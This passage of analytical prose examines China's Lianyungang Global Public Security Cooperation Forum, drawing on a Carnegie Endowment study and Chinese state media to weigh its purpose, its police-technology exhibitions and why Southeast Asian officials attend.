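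*A New World Cop on the Beat?* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, contains the fullest independent account of the forum. China's Ministry of Public Security started the forum in 2015 for 12 Eurasian countries, to help protect projects along a railway corridor to Europe. The forum met online in 2020 and did not meet in 2019 or 2021.

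The ministry revived the forum in 2022 as part of the Global Security Initiative, President Xi Jinping's proposal for a new approach to international security. It renamed the event the Global Public Security Cooperation Forum, gave it an international board and made the China Friendship Association its organiser. The association is officially non-governmental, though some researchers allege that it is a front for the ministry's intelligence work. The minister, Wang Xiaohong, has given the keynote speech in recent years. This history supports the word "packages" in Hoang's title, since the ministry made the event look less Chinese while keeping a leading role in it.

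Greitens and her co-authors also give a reason to call the approach state-centred. They trace the Global Security Initiative to a doctrine Xi announced in 2014, which puts the security of Communist Party rule first. They argue that China is now promoting this idea abroad, along with the police methods and surveillance tools that go with it. The forum is also an efficient way for Chinese officials to meet people. The researchers counted 49 high-level ministry meetings around the 2024 session, close to 40% of all the Chinese security diplomacy they recorded that year.

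Their evidence on Southeast Asia is relevant but does not quite measure what Hoang describes. The region accounted for 27.4% of the bilateral meetings that China's internal-security leaders held between 2022 and 2025, more than any other. That figure covers meetings of every kind, so it does not show whether more Southeast Asians are going to Lianyungang. A later Carnegie Endowment piece (2026) also treats Southeast Asia as a priority for Chinese police training and the Lianyungang forum as one of the main meeting places for senior officials.

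China describes the same event as a public service. Xinhua's *Conference spotlights unity in security governance to bolster global stability* (2026) reported that the organisers had invited more than 2,100 people from 139 countries, regions and international organisations to the session that opened on 9 September 2026. They were to discuss drugs, terrorism, immigration and cybersecurity, and to set up an alliance against telephone and online fraud. Xinhua's *China ready to strengthen global public security governance with all* (2026) reported that Wang promised to work with "all parties" and met the Vietnamese and Myanmar ministers responsible for the police the same day. The year before, the Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Hong Lei Attends the 2025 Conference* (2025) had linked the forum to the Global Security Initiative and to the "shared future" that Hoang analysed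 in 2019.

On technology, the Chinese account largely agrees with hers. The organisers invited 45 Chinese companies to the forum's first technology exhibition in 2024, and by 2026 Xinhua counted more than 100. One section covered services for exporting equipment. An exhibitor showed a drone that can identify a target and catch it in a net, and said possible targets included stray animals, fugitives and unauthorised drones. In *GT on the spot* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, foreign officials praised China for supplying police technology. None of this shows how much equipment Southeast Asian governments bought or how their police use it.

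The main disagreement is about purpose, and the two descriptions can both be partly true. Southeast Asian governments have their own reasons to attend, above all the region's scam centres. Hoang wrote in January 2026 that these cost Americans at least US$10 billion in 2024, and that Washington had also responded by deploying agents and putting pressure on local governments. A minister could go to Lianyungang for help against fraud without wanting to copy China's political policing. Outsiders have difficulty checking the results because, as Greitens and colleagues note, the organisers do not publish the documents agreed at the forum's specialist meetings or name their signatories.
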